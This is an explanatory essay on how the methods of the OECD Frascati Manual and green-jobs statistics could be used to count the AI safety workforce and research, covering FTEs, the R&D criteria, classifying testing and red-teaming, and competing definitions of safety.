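# Measuring the AI safety workforce and its funding with the methods of official research and green-jobs statistics

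## What an AI safety workforce count is for, and where the methods come from

AI safety is work intended to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. The people who do it hold different kinds of jobs. An interpretability researcher at an AI company studies the inner workings of a trained model to find out why it behaves as it does. An evaluator at a government institute tests new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. A policy analyst at a think tank drafts rules for AI developers. A grantmaker at a foundation decides which safety projects to fund.

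All four belong to the AI safety workforce, which is everyone whose paid work serves AI safety. Not all of them do AI safety research, which is research whose stated purpose is to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. The grantmaker does no research, and the analyst may or may not. Fewer still do alignment research, the part of safety research that aims to make systems pursue intended goals. A count of safety researchers can therefore be much smaller than a count of the safety workforce, even when both are correct.

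The most quoted estimate of the whole AI safety workforce is about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025 (one full-time equivalent, or FTE, is one person's full-time work for a year). It comes from listing organisations and estimating the staff of each, and it is the figure to test against the methods of official statistics. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) made a newer, rough count that covers only safety staff at the leading AI companies. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, Olson found about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. Mentat also objects that the column does not define "safety", although alignment research, content moderation and policy are different jobs. Subtracting the 373 from the 1,100 does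 not give a reliable count of staff outside those companies, because the two counts may define safety differently.

### Who uses a count, and for what

Charitable funders and career advisers want to know how neglected a problem is because, other things being equal, one more person or grant is likely to add more when fewer people already work on it. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated for this purpose that around 400 people were working directly on reducing the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI (human extinction, or something comparably final), with about three quarters of them in technical research. 80,000 Hours, the careers advice organisation that published the estimate, gave a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000.

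The top of that range is five times the bottom, but it may be good enough for judging whether the field is neglected. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote in an undated comment that he was pretty confident the number working on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that nobody intended) was in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands. A funder comparing AI safety with a field that employs hundreds of thousands doesn't need a more precise figure. Still, "thousands" for misalignment alone is somewhat hard to reconcile with 1,100 FTEs for all of AI safety. This could be partly because Todd meant individual people, whereas the larger list converts people into full-time work.

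Governments have a more demanding use for the count. A ministry that sets the budget of an AI safety institute may want to know how much research the country already does, who does it, and whether last year's spending made the field grow. Answering the last question requires two counts made with the same method. An error that stays the same from year to year has little effect on the growth rate, but a change of method can make the field appear to grow when it hasn't.

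Training programmes want to know what kinds of people employers lack. MATS Research, part of a programme that prepares new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. It found that many organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise juniors, which limited hiring even where money was available. A grand total would not have shown this shortage, since a field can grow while it is short of supervisors. A count for this purpose has to separate roles and levels of seniority, and include vacancies as well as filled posts. The interviews cannot replace such a count, because MATS Research chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and described the result as a synthesis of impressions.

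### The Frascati Manual

Statistical agencies have been counting a similarly scattered activity, research and development (R&D), for more than sixty years. Kuusisto and Flowers (2024), in *Frascati Manual and Evolution in the Collection of Data on Work*, trace the effort to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, which made Western governments want to know how much research was taking place in their own economies. Their source for this is a personal communication from Chris Freeman, the economist who drafted the manual's first edition. Plenty of data existed, but countries had not agreed on how to treat it, so nobody could compare figures between countries.

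The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a 60-page manual on measuring research and development (R&D) in 1963. It is called the Frascati Manual, after the Italian town where experts first drafted it. The current edition, the seventh, dates from 2015 and has 402 pages. The manual is now the international standard for defining and measuring R&D, inside and outside the OECD.

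Its central definition has changed little in that time. OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) defines R&D as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge", together with work to devise new applications of existing knowledge. The definition covers any subject and any employer, so statisticians can apply it to a field like AI safety.

The procedure of 1963, as Kuusisto and Flowers relate it, had three steps:

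1. Add up all the activity of specialised research organisations.
2. Subtract the part of that activity that is not research.
3. Add the research that goes on in other places, such as production units and teaching establishments.

Lists of AI safety organisations handle the first step fairly well and the second to some extent. The third is harder, because it would mean finding the safety work done by a university group that calls itself a machine learning lab, or by an engineering team whose main job is a product. The 1963 Frascati Manual largely left out individual inventors working at home because the data were too hard to collect. Data on independent safety researchers who live on small grants are hard to collect too.

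From the start, the Manual divided the economy into business, government, private non-profit organisations and higher education. The four jobs described above span three of these sectors, since the analyst and the grantmaker would usually both work in the non-profit one, and no single list of employers covers them all. The OECD observes that R&D is highly concentrated, above all in business, but also widely spread across the economy. AI safety looks much the same, with a few large teams that are easy to find and many small ones that are hard to find.

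The Manual also defines terms for research spending. A performer is the organisation that carries out the research, as opposed to the one that pays for it. Intramural spending is on research done inside the reporting organisation, and extramural spending is on research done outside it, either for the organisation or with its funding. Double counting happens when the same person, hour or sum of money enters a total more than once. For example, if a foundation gives a university $1 million for safety research and both report it, adding the two figures gives a total of $2 million.

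One of the Manual's original aims was to let a country state its total R&D spending as a share of national output. The OECD lists policy evaluation and target setting among the uses of such totals. The equivalent for AI safety would be safety research as a share of all AI research, which requires counting both by the same rules. Olson's 3.4% is instead a share of all employees at four companies, including sales staff and lawyers.

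### Green jobs and the missing code

Agencies that count jobs usually start from two standard sets of codes. Industry codes classify employers by what they produce, and occupation codes classify workers by the type of work they do. When the US Congress and the states began to want figures on green employment, neither the North American industry codes nor the American occupation codes had a green or environmental grouping, as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in its *Comment Request* (2010). For example, a mechanical engineer who works on wind turbines has the same occupation code as one who works on oil pumps.

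AI safety has the same gap. An interpretability researcher and a colleague who makes the model run faster are both coded as computer scientists, and their employer is coded as a technology company. A government evaluator is coded under public administration. No combination of existing codes can separate safety workers from their colleagues.

In *Exploring Green Jobs (UK)*, Leah Harris, a statistician at the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), explained why the problem has no quick fix. She pointed out that users mean different things by "green", that the term includes emerging kinds of work that are hard to fit into existing classifications, as the digital economy has been, and that greenness is a matter of degree. These difficulties also apply to AI safety. People disagree about whether it includes keeping a chatbot from producing hate speech. Jobs such as testing models for deception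 are newer than most of the classification codes. And an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may also work on making it more helpful, so the job is only partly safety work.

The Bureau dealt with this problem by first defining environmental activity and then counting the jobs attached to it in any industry or occupation. It planned to look both for employers that produce green goods and services and for employers that use environmentally friendly methods to make something else. The distinction is useful for AI safety because a search for safety products would find a company that sells safety tests to others but miss one that keeps a team to make its own product safer.

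Harris notes that the British government used the idea of green jobs to win support for its environmental policies, and that the introduction to its 2020 ten-point plan for a "green industrial revolution" included estimates from an ONS survey. Organisations face a similar temptation with AI safety counts, since a charity that raises money by arguing that the field is neglected gains from a low count and a company that wants to look responsible gains from a high one. This is a good reason to settle the definition before anyone sees the total.

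### People, hours and employers

The count depends heavily on the unit used, as an invented example shows. A non-profit has ten full-time staff, of whom eight test AI systems for dangerous abilities and two work on an unrelated data privacy project. A large AI company that is on no list of safety organisations has six full-time engineers who each work on safety for half their hours.

| Way of counting | Non-profit | AI company | Total |
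|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount of people who do safety work | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| FTEs of safety work | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| All staff of listed organisations | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Headcount is the number of people who contribute, however little time they give. Full-time equivalents (FTEs) are the hours spent on the activity in a year divided by the hours of a normal full-time year, so the six engineers count as three FTEs. The OECD treats these as separate measures of R&D staff, and one can't be substituted for the other. An organisation would use the headcount of 14 to decide how many conference places to book and the 11 FTEs to estimate how much work gets done.

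The bottom row is an organisation-based count, which identifies qualifying industries, firms or organisations and counts all or some of the jobs in them. The upper rows come from an activity-based count, which identifies qualifying work by what each worker does, regardless of employer. The totals of 10 and 11 are close only because two errors in the organisation-based count nearly cancel. It includes two people who do no safety work and misses three FTEs of safety work. Agreement between the two totals is therefore weak evidence that either method works.

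A register is the list from which a survey or census draws. Here the register holds one organisation. Coverage is the share of the true population that the register and its data reach, which here is 8 people out of 14.

The 14 is a stock, the number of people in post on a certain date. The number who join or leave over a year is a flow. Someone who worked full-time on safety from January to June and then quit adds half an FTE to the year's total and nothing to the headcount on 31 December. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University estimates both a stock and a flow for people who build AI systems in the United States: about 519,000 workers as of March 2026, and 331,445 job postings during 2025. The postings equal nearly two thirds of the workforce, but the workforce almost certainly grew by a smaller share that year, because employers also advertise to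 replace people who leave, and some posts stay empty.

"Organisation-based" and "activity-based" counts differ in the unit that the statistician picks out, which is the employer (or a whole industry of employers) in the first and the worker in the second. The terms can mislead because both methods take activity into account. The ONS, for example, publishes an industry-based and an occupation-based estimate of green jobs, and it classifies green industries, too, by the activities they carry out. Apostel and Barslund (2024), in *Measuring and characterising green jobs*, make the same distinction between "entity-level" and "occupation-specific" measurement.

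The choice can change the answer several times over. In March 2026 the ONS estimated green jobs by industry at 652,100 FTEs in 2024, about 2.4% of all FTE employment in the UK. By occupation, 13% of working adults in Great Britain had a green job in mid-2025. The populations differ slightly, and the second figure is self-reported in a survey, but much of the difference must come from the unit. The 13% includes anyone whose main job was green in any part, so a person who spends an hour a week on green work counts in full. Only 3% of respondents said they always worked on green activities.

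## Which AI safety work counts as research and development

Under the Frascati Manual, an engineer who invents a test of whether AI models can help build a biological weapon is doing R&D, but a colleague who runs the finished test on each new model usually isn't, even on the same team. Both belong to the AI safety workforce, but a count of AI safety research that followed the manual would include only the first.

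Work counts as AI safety research only if it has a safety purpose and is research. The Manual has detailed rules for deciding whether work is research.

### Three types of R&D

The OECD divides R&D into basic research, applied research and experimental development. Basic research is experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn about the foundations of phenomena, "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research also aims at new knowledge but is directed mainly towards a specific practical goal. Experimental development draws on knowledge from research and practical experience, and adds to it, to create new products or processes or improve existing ones.

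Interpretability work can involve all three types of research and development. Studying how a language model represents true and false statements is basic research. Looking for a way to detect lying from those representations is applied research. Building a lie detector that is fast and reliable enough to run on a commercial model is experimental development.

Basic research has no application in view, but some of it can still count as AI safety research. The OECD distinguishes pure from oriented basic research. People do oriented basic research because they expect it to provide a broad base of knowledge for solving present or future problems, and much interpretability work fits that description. Pure basic research seeks no economic or social benefit, so it can't be AI safety research, which by definition has a purpose, even if its results later make AI safer.

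The word "development" causes more confusion than "research". In business, product development means the whole path from an idea to a product on sale. Experimental development is one possible stage on that path, and it ends when the work no longer meets the criteria for R&D. An engineer who uses standard methods to add a parental-control switch to a chatbot is developing a product but not doing R&D.

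### The five criteria

The OECD requires an activity to meet five criteria, all of them at least in principle:

- Novel: the work aims at new findings.
- Creative: it rests on original concepts or hypotheses that are not obvious.
- Uncertain: at the start, nobody can say precisely what the outcome will be or how much time and money it will take.
- Systematic: people plan the work, budget for it, and keep records of the process and the outcome.
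- Transferable or reproducible: other researchers could use the results and reproduce them.

For a business, findings are novel if they are new to the business and not already in use in its industry. Copying, imitation and reverse engineering don't qualify. An AI company that applies a published safety technique to its own model is not doing R&D unless it has to solve a new technical problem to make the technique work. Repeating someone else's experiment can count as novel if it turns up discrepancies. Secrecy makes the criterion harder to apply, because two AI companies that separately invent the same method and don't publish it will both report novel research, with no way of knowing about each other's work.

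The OECD's creativity criterion for R&D excludes routine changes to products and processes. It also requires human input, so every R&D project needs a researcher's contribution. On a plain reading of this 2015 rule, an experiment that AI agents carry out could count if a researcher directs it, but not if the agents design and run it without any researcher, however original the results.

To count as research and development, work must involve uncertainty about the science or the technology. A prototype built to test a risky technical idea counts, but a pre-production unit built to obtain a legal certificate does not. Doubt about whether customers will buy a product isn't enough.

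An independent safety researcher working alone can meet the systematic criterion with a small grant, a plan and written records. An engineer who spends an afternoon trying to trick a chatbot without a plan or notes does not meet the criterion.

Results can be transferable without being public. The OECD accepts that businesses will keep their findings secret, provided they record them for other researchers in the business. Failed projects also qualify. AI companies do not publish everything they learn about their own models, so a survey using the Frascati criteria would include safety research that a count of published papers would miss.

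Checking every project against five criteria takes a lot of work, and the OECD lets statisticians count most projects at research institutes and research universities as R&D because of where they take place. Statisticians should still check individual projects at businesses and at institutions that are not wholly devoted to R&D. A government AI safety institute that both studies models and tests them for regulators would need these project-level checks, even if its name suggests that it is a research institute.

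### Testing, policy advice and grants

The OECD excludes routine tests from R&D, even when research staff carry them out, along with routine compliance with standards and regulations. For example, it counts a special programme of blood tests for patients taking a new drug as R&D, but not blood tests at an ordinary check-up. The laboratory technique may be identical, but the programme is meant to produce knowledge about the drug, while the doctor at a check-up wants to know about one patient.

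Staff at a testing laboratory do R&D when they devise new or substantially improved testing methods, but generally not when they run existing tests. Ordinary testing can still count if a research unit does it mainly for its own research, as when a team uses a standard benchmark to find out whether its new training method works.

Similarly, security work counts as R&D if it develops new and original encryption or security techniques rather than applying standard ones. An engineer who uses ordinary methods to protect an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft may be doing important safety work, but that work isn't R&D.

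The OECD does not count close support for government action and legislation as R&D, including policy advice, legal advice and dealings with the media. Applying established criteria to a policy decision is not R&D either, even when a scientific adviser does it, but developing a better method for making such decisions can be. Research that gives decision makers thorough knowledge of a social, economic or natural phenomenon can also count, if it meets academic standards as well as the five criteria. The OECD warns of a significant risk that consultants will present their work as R&D when it isn't.

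Raising, managing and distributing research grants is not R&D, whether a ministry or a charity does it. A foundation whose staff only fund safety research therefore has no researchers to report. Central finance and personnel staff, cleaners and security guards also do not count as R&D personnel, although part of their cost is included in the research organisation's spending as overheads.

### Software and machine learning

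Most technical work on AI safety involves writing software, and most software development is not R&D. Under the OECD's 2015 rules, a software project qualifies only if its completion depends on a scientific or technological advance and it aims to resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty systematically. The OECD counts new algorithms based on new techniques as R&D, but not building applications with known methods, adapting a product to a particular use without significantly improving the underlying program, or routine debugging of existing systems.

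These rules predate today's AI industry. The OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement*, which complements the 2015 Manual, extends them to machine-learning projects. The OECD's February 2025 consultation draft goes through the stages of such a project as set out in CRISP-ML(Q), an industrial standard. It describes its comments on the stages as an initial reflection, so survey designers should check the final guidance. The table adds an invented safety example to each stage.

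| Stage | Treatment in the 2025 draft | Safety example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Technical planning counts; dealing with legal constraints does not | Working out whether a new kind of filter could recognise requests for weapons advice counts |
| Data preparation | Counts only as an integral and exclusive part of an R&D project | Labelling deceptive answers for an experiment counts; labelling customer complaints for everyday moderation does not |
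| Model engineering | Experimental development at best in most cases, unless a separate project only studies the model's features | Finding a new way to train a model to refuse dangerous requests counts as development |
| Evaluation | Depends on whether the R&D needs it and on the kind of uncertainty it resolves | Testing whether the new training worked, in order to improve it, counts |
| Deployment | Depends on the kind of uncertainty that remains | Installing a finished filter does not count |
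| Monitoring and maintenance | Strongest presumption against, unless the whole cycle has to start again | Reviewing conversations that the filter has flagged does not count |

The entry for model engineering may surprise people at AI companies, who often call this work research. The OECD observes that practitioners mostly take models from available libraries and apply them to their own data. That description fits frontier model training poorly, because a company may well have to solve new technical problems at this stage. The exception for projects that only study a model's features is useful for AI safety because it nearly describes interpretability.

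Monitoring is generally not R&D, but the OECD treats the development of new AI systems for automated monitoring as a project in its own right. A team that invents a better way to detect misuse can therefore be doing R&D, even though the team that operates the detector is not.

Evaluation is the hardest stage to classify, and the OECD draft's short entry on it leaves much to judgement. The same draft summarises a more practical rule from 2016 guidance by HM Revenue and Customs, the UK tax authority. Under that guidance, testing counts as research and development when it is meant to feed back into development, but not when developers have already resolved the technical uncertainties and only want to confirm that the product works. Performance and security tests count only if they help assess a clear hypothesis.

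The guidance is for deciding who gets tax relief, so it need not match the statistical rules, but on this point it agrees with the 2015 Manual, which counts testing a prototype as R&D if the main objective is to make further improvements. The OECD also describes an Australian tax example in which a farming technology company wants to predict soil moisture from satellite images and weather data. The company repeatedly trains an algorithm on different sets of variables and tests the accuracy of each version. All the testing counts as part of the experiment because each result helps the company reach a conclusion about its hypothesis.

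A company may be unwilling to separate research from the rest of its technical work. Amazon told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that any dividing line in its accounts would be imprecise, because it researches, designs, develops and maintains its services at the same time. Yet its published accounts report R&D tax credits, as the OECD notes, so the company presumably draws some line when it has a reason to. An AI company could likewise tell a statistician that any line between research and other work in its safety teams would be imprecise. The OECD advises encouraging companies to keep records that separate R&D from other work, and to make prudent judgements where they can.

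The boundary of R&D will also move. The OECD points out that automation can make the stages of a machine-learning project routine, which would raise doubts about whether they still count as R&D. Designing a test for dangerous abilities takes original thought today. If software could generate such tests on demand, producing another one would no longer count as R&D, though it might be just as useful.

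### Eight cases

The OECD has not ruled on AI safety work specifically, so the classifications below apply its general rules to eight common activities. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find ways to make it misbehave, and it is "exploratory" when the attackers are looking for failures that nobody has listed yet.

| Activity | R&D? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a new interpretability method | Yes | It seeks new knowledge, and nobody knows in advance whether the method will work |
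| Developing a new dangerous-capability test | Yes | Devising new or substantially improved testing methods is R&D |
| Rerunning the same test before a release | Usually no | It is routine testing, unless developers use the results to resolve a technical problem |
| Exploratory red-teaming | If planned and recorded | It can reveal new kinds of failure, but an unrecorded search is not systematic |
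| Running a deployed misuse filter | No | It is monitoring and maintenance |
| Writing a governance study | If it produces new knowledge | Original research for decision makers counts; applying established criteria does not |
| Lobbying | No | It is close support for policy action |
| Running a training fellowship | In part | The fellows' original research counts; teaching and administration do not |

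The verdict on the pre-release rerun is the most contestable of these, because medicine offers a precedent on each side. An ordinary blood test is routine even though its result is unknown beforehand, so uncertainty about whether the new model will pass is a weak argument for counting the rerun as R&D. Drug trials offer a better one. A new drug goes through three phases of trials on human volunteers before it goes on sale, and the OECD treats all three as R&D by convention. A dangerous-capability test on an unreleased model looks rather like the third phase, since both are systematic safety checks on something new before the public can use it.

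The OECD compares the evaluation of machine-learning models with phase 3 trials, but it does not extend the convention to these evaluations and still asks what uncertainty each one resolves. A test that managers use only to decide whether to release a model settles no technical question that the developers are working on. If the developers respond to a failure by looking for a new way to train the model, and then test it again, the testing becomes part of their experiment and counts as R&D. Two companies could therefore run the same test for the same number of hours and correctly report different amounts of R&D. Surveys need to cover what each company did with the results as well as how many hours it spent on testing.

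If a red team tests several models to learn whether they become easier to manipulate over long conversations, and writes up what it finds, its work would meet all five criteria. Trying known tricks on a finished product and passing the successful ones to engineers for patching is closer to trouble-shooting, which the OECD excludes because it mostly leads to minor modifications. If a fault needs new research, the OECD counts that research as "feedback" R&D.

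A new dangerous-capability test doesn't always count as research and development. Writing fifty more questions in the format of an existing test is routine unless something about the method is new. A governance study of whether inspectors could detect a secret AI training run from a data centre's electricity use would probably count, if the researchers used sound methods and recorded them. A memo that applies a government's existing risk criteria to a newly released model would not, even though nobody has written about that model before.

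Fellowships can combine training, research and administration. The OECD excludes vocational training but includes doctoral students' research, and it counts both the students and their supervisors as R&D personnel. Fellows on independent programmes are often not doctoral students, so their work counts only if it meets the five criteria. If a fellowship has two weeks of classes and ten weeks of original research under a mentor, the ten weeks could count, and so could the mentor's time on the research. The time staff spend selecting fellows and paying their stipends could not.

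The line between R&D and other AI safety work doesn't match the usual division between technical and policy work. A political scientist writing a governance study may be doing R&D, while a software engineer running a misuse filter is not. Estimates that count people by technical and non-technical role, as Hilton's did, therefore can't show how many of them do R&D.

### Safety work that is not research

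One objection to these rules is that they leave out much of the work that protects people. A misuse filter may stop an attack this year, while an interpretability project may never produce anything a company can use. A pre-release test can keep a dangerous model off the market, and lobbying can make such tests compulsory. Governments and funders who see only the research figure may conclude that little safety work is being done, or fund new methods when the shortage is of people to apply them.

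The objection is right about the value of the work, but that isn't a reason to call it research. Statistics on medical research leave out ordinary blood tests, and nobody thinks the tests are unimportant as a result. The R&D figure measures only how much effort goes into producing new knowledge. Adding all the testing and monitoring would make it useless for that purpose and prevent any comparison with R&D figures for other fields.

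A statistician can meet most of the objection by publishing a second figure for safety work that is not R&D. Suppose a team of ten people spends a year developing dangerous-capability tests. The next year, two of them keep improving the tests and the other eight run them on new models. The R&D figure falls 80%, from ten full-time equivalents to two, which on its own would look like a collapse in safety effort. The second figure rises from zero to eight, so readers can see that most of the team moved from developing tests to running them.

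A second line for testing and monitoring would probably make the research line more accurate too. The OECD is concerned that companies may increasingly combine all their technology work and report it as R&D. A survey with only a line for safety research gives them a reason to do this, because any safety team they don't report as research is left out of the statistics. With a second line, a company can have its testing and monitoring counted without calling them research.

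No ready-made standard exists for the second line, "other safety work". The Frascati rules exclude lobbying, grantmaking and running a filter from R&D, but they do not define which other jobs belong beside them. UNESCO has a wider category, scientific and technological activities, which the OECD uses for work closely related to R&D, such as testing and technical information services. That category would cover some of the second line, though hardly lobbying. Whoever compiles the line would have to define it and list its activities separately, because a single total could grow through more lobbying while the number of people testing models fell.

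## Which research counts as safety research

Suppose a company trains a language model on people's ratings of its answers. The model learns to refuse requests for weapons advice and also becomes helpful enough to sell. If the training method is new, the work may well meet the five criteria for research, but a statistician still has to decide whether it is safety research.

Statisticians can decide whether research counts as safety research by what the researchers or their funders want to achieve (a purpose test), what the work consists of (a content test), or whether it makes AI safer (an effect test). For example, defining AI safety research as research whose stated purpose is to prevent serious harm is a purpose test.

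### Why official counts leave out effects

The ONS found that many users of green-jobs statistics would like an effect test, based on whether each job has a neutral or positive impact on the environment. It decided instead to count activities regardless of their wider impact. Its example is a wind farm, which reduces the UK's carbon emissions but may displace local plants and animals. Under an effect test, someone would have to decide whether the carbon savings outweigh the damage to wildlife before counting the farm's engineers.

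A survey can't settle such questions, because employers know what their staff do but often don't know what difference the work ultimately makes. Eurostat's *Environmental goods and services sector accounts handbook* (2016), written for the EU's national statistical offices, lists "real effect" among the possible tests. It notes that establishing this effect would require a detailed analysis of a product's entire life cycle, and that the information needed is usually lacking.

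Effects are even harder to judge in AI safety, where much of the research is about systems that don't exist yet. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judged this poorly and that even human judgements were sometimes contradictory. Some people doubt that the research helps at all. One reader of Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an analysis of company publications, commented that the world would be slightly safer if AI companies had no safety teams. If that reader applied an effect test, none of those teams would count.

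Because the count ignores effects, it measures effort rather than success. A project that achieves nothing, or makes matters worse, counts as much as one of the same size that produces a breakthrough. The number of safety researchers could double without AI becoming any safer. This limitation seems acceptable for a workforce count, as long as nobody presents the count as a measure of safety.

### Purpose and content

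Eurostat's accounts of environmental goods and services count an activity as environmental if its primary purpose is to reduce pressures on the environment or to use natural resources more efficiently. But "purpose" could mean a producer's real motive, the aim written into a law, or the intentions a producer declares, and motives and intentions are hard to observe. The accounts also include products such as zero-emission cars, which people buy mainly for transport.

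In practice, therefore, Eurostat relies mostly on "technical nature", a content test under which a product qualifies if it is technically suited to reducing pressure on the environment, whatever the producer's motive. *Measuring the green economy* (McDowall and Fuchs, 2025), a review funded by the ONS, points out that this test is much broader than a test of main purpose. The technical nature test also leaves some cases undecided, so the European Commission published a list of 46 groups of products and 46 groups of activities to help countries make the same choices.

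The OECD's Frascati Manual lets statisticians divide each organisation's research by socio-economic objective, such as health, energy or defence. Its chapter on government budgets gives the example of a defence ministry that funds research on fuel cells to power remote military sites. The research is about energy, but its primary objective is defence, so it counts as defence research.

For these budget figures, the OECD collects the research objective from the funder, because the organisation doing the research is less likely to be able to supply it. The choice of source could matter a lot for AI safety. A foundation might pay a university group to study how neural networks generalise in the hope of preventing a catastrophe, while the group regards the work as ordinary machine-learning theory. The work would then count as safety research only if it were classified by the funder's purpose.

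The OECD's list of 14 research objectives does not include AI safety, though a country could add it to its own list. The OECD does not recommend dividing business research by objective, since companies are unlikely to think of their research in terms of society's goals. An AI company with a dedicated safety team could probably classify its research this way more easily than most businesses, but when it pays for the research itself, no outside funder can confirm the classification.

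### Research with two purposes

The table applies the three tests to five disputed kinds of research. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail.

| Research | Main purpose | Content | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | Counts if the main aim is to prevent harm, not to improve the product | Counts if the list of safety topics includes alignment training | Disputed: answers may be safer, but better products may also speed up AI development |
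| Interpretability used to improve capability | Does not count | Counts, because the methods are the same | Disputed: the same findings may later help to detect dangerous behaviour |
| Adversarial robustness | Counts for stopping a chatbot from giving weapons advice, not for sorting holiday photos | Depends on whether the list covers all AI systems or only the most capable | Depends on what the system could do if it failed |
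| Fairness and privacy | Counts if discrimination or loss of privacy is a serious harm | Depends on the list | Easier to observe, because the harm is already happening |
| AI security | Counts for keeping a dangerous model from criminals, not for protecting trade secrets | Counts either way if the list includes security | Disputed: keeping a model secret may also hinder outside safety researchers |

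A purpose test classifies interpretability research better than a content test does, because it can separate a team looking for signs of deception from one using the same tools to raise a model's test scores. It works less well for research on human feedback, where the company often wants a model that is both safer and more useful, and nobody could say which aim comes first. The OECD has the same difficulty with an aircraft project that a government funds mainly for military reasons but also to encourage exports. In international statistics, the whole project counts as defence. By that rule, a large AI project with safety as a close second aim would add nothing to the safety total.

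A less strict rule also counts projects in which safety is an equal aim. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) applied this rule to 69,290 papers accepted at ten AI conferences from 2020 to 2025. A language model first identified 3,172 of them as safety research. A second model then rated the safety aim of each as a side note, an equal aim or the primary aim. The study dropped the 990 papers, almost a third, in which safety was a side note.

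For a workforce count, the equal-aim rule seems better, but it gives companies an incentive to add a sentence about safety to every project plan. Statisticians can guard against this by also checking each project's content. If a company says a project aims to reduce dangerous answers but measures only customer satisfaction, preventing harm is probably not an equal aim.

Published research is a poor guide to how much of this mixed work there is. Finke used a language model to sort OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publications into safety, capabilities and other work, based only on their titles. A reader objected that these companies rarely publish research that improves their best models, while many do publish commercially useful safety work. If that is right, counting publications overstates safety's share of company research.

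### Narrow and broad definitions

People also disagree about which harms count. A narrow definition covers only catastrophic risks. According to Silva, this definition dominates leading AI companies' safety frameworks, the policies that specify which dangerous abilities require safeguards. Most of these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's also cover discrimination. Hilton's estimate for 80,000 Hours was narrow too, since it counted only work on existential risk.

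The usual argument for the narrow definition is about stakes. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying in 2023 that other issues cease to matter once humanity is extinct. A broader definition could also mislead a funder who wanted to know whether efforts against catastrophe are neglected. Companies want reliable products anyway, so a total that includes all work on reliability could make those efforts look much larger than they are.

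Supporters of a broad definition reply that AI already harms people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a "distraction argument" that focusing on unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from present harms, especially to marginalised communities. Silva measures the field with the narrow definition but objects to it, arguing that whether a harm counts as a catastrophe or as bias depends on who suffers it rather than on its severity. None of the 2,182 safety papers that remained in Silva's study named Black or African-diaspora communities. Silva acknowledges that the definitions themselves put most research on race under ethics, so the study also looked at where papers appeared and what vocabulary they used.

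The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project, chose a broad definition to cover most of what people mean by AI safety. ETO's *How we define AI safety* includes research on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported in 2024 that some people in the field had criticized the widening of the term beyond existential risk, while others had praised it.

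The three definitions below differ in more than breadth.

| Topic | Silva | ETO | Roytburg and Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human intentions | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Robustness of narrow image-recognition models | Reliability | Safety | Safety |
| Bias in language models | Usually ethics | Safety | Ethics |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Ethics | Mostly excluded | Ethics |
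| Public policy | Safety or ethics, depending on the risk | Mostly excluded | Ethics |

Roytburg and Miller exclude protection against traditional cybersecurity threats from safety research, and ETO excludes the use of AI to detect intruders in other computer systems. Silva counts attacks that extract private data from large language models as safety research but puts most other privacy research under ethics.

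A broad definition of safety research can produce a smaller percentage than a narrow one. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* used a broad definition and found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of AI research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a narrow definition and found only 2,328 papers from 2019 to 2026, but they made up 4.2% of papers at three selective conferences, and 8.3% in 2026. The narrow share is higher because ETO compared safety articles with a far larger body of AI research.

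Two narrow counts can also disagree about which area of safety research is largest. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found that adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, while Silva found that interpretability and related work made up more than half of safety papers in 2020. The studies covered different conferences, and Silva found only 34 safety papers that year, but part of the difference may come from which robustness papers each study counted as safety research.

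### How far labellers agree

Two people could agree often by luck if most papers deserve the same label. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items the labellers agree on, and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Silva had a language model from a different company relabel samples of the papers using the same instructions. When sorting papers into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning, the two models agreed on 95% of papers, with a kappa of 0.85. They agreed less often on whether the safety or ethics aim was more than a side note, with 85% agreement and a kappa of only 0.46. The last two figures imply that chance alone would produce about 72% agreement on that question, since (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) is about 0.46.

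Kappa can understate agreement when one label is much more common than the other. Silva also reports Gwet's AC1, which was 0.79 for agreement on the aim. Judging how central an aim was still proved harder for the models than identifying the topic, and a count of dual-purpose research depends on that judgement. One of the study's authors reviewed the disagreements and agreed with the original model in 29 of 34 cases about the aim. The review covered only papers on which the models disagreed, so it can't show how often both were wrong.

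Roytburg and Miller checked 120 decisions about whether to include a paper as safety or ethics research. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 111 of them. One agreed with the language model on 109 and the other on 113. The paper reports a kappa of 0.925 between the annotators, but 111 divided by 120 is also 0.925, so the figure appears to be agreement not corrected for chance, and the real kappa would be lower.

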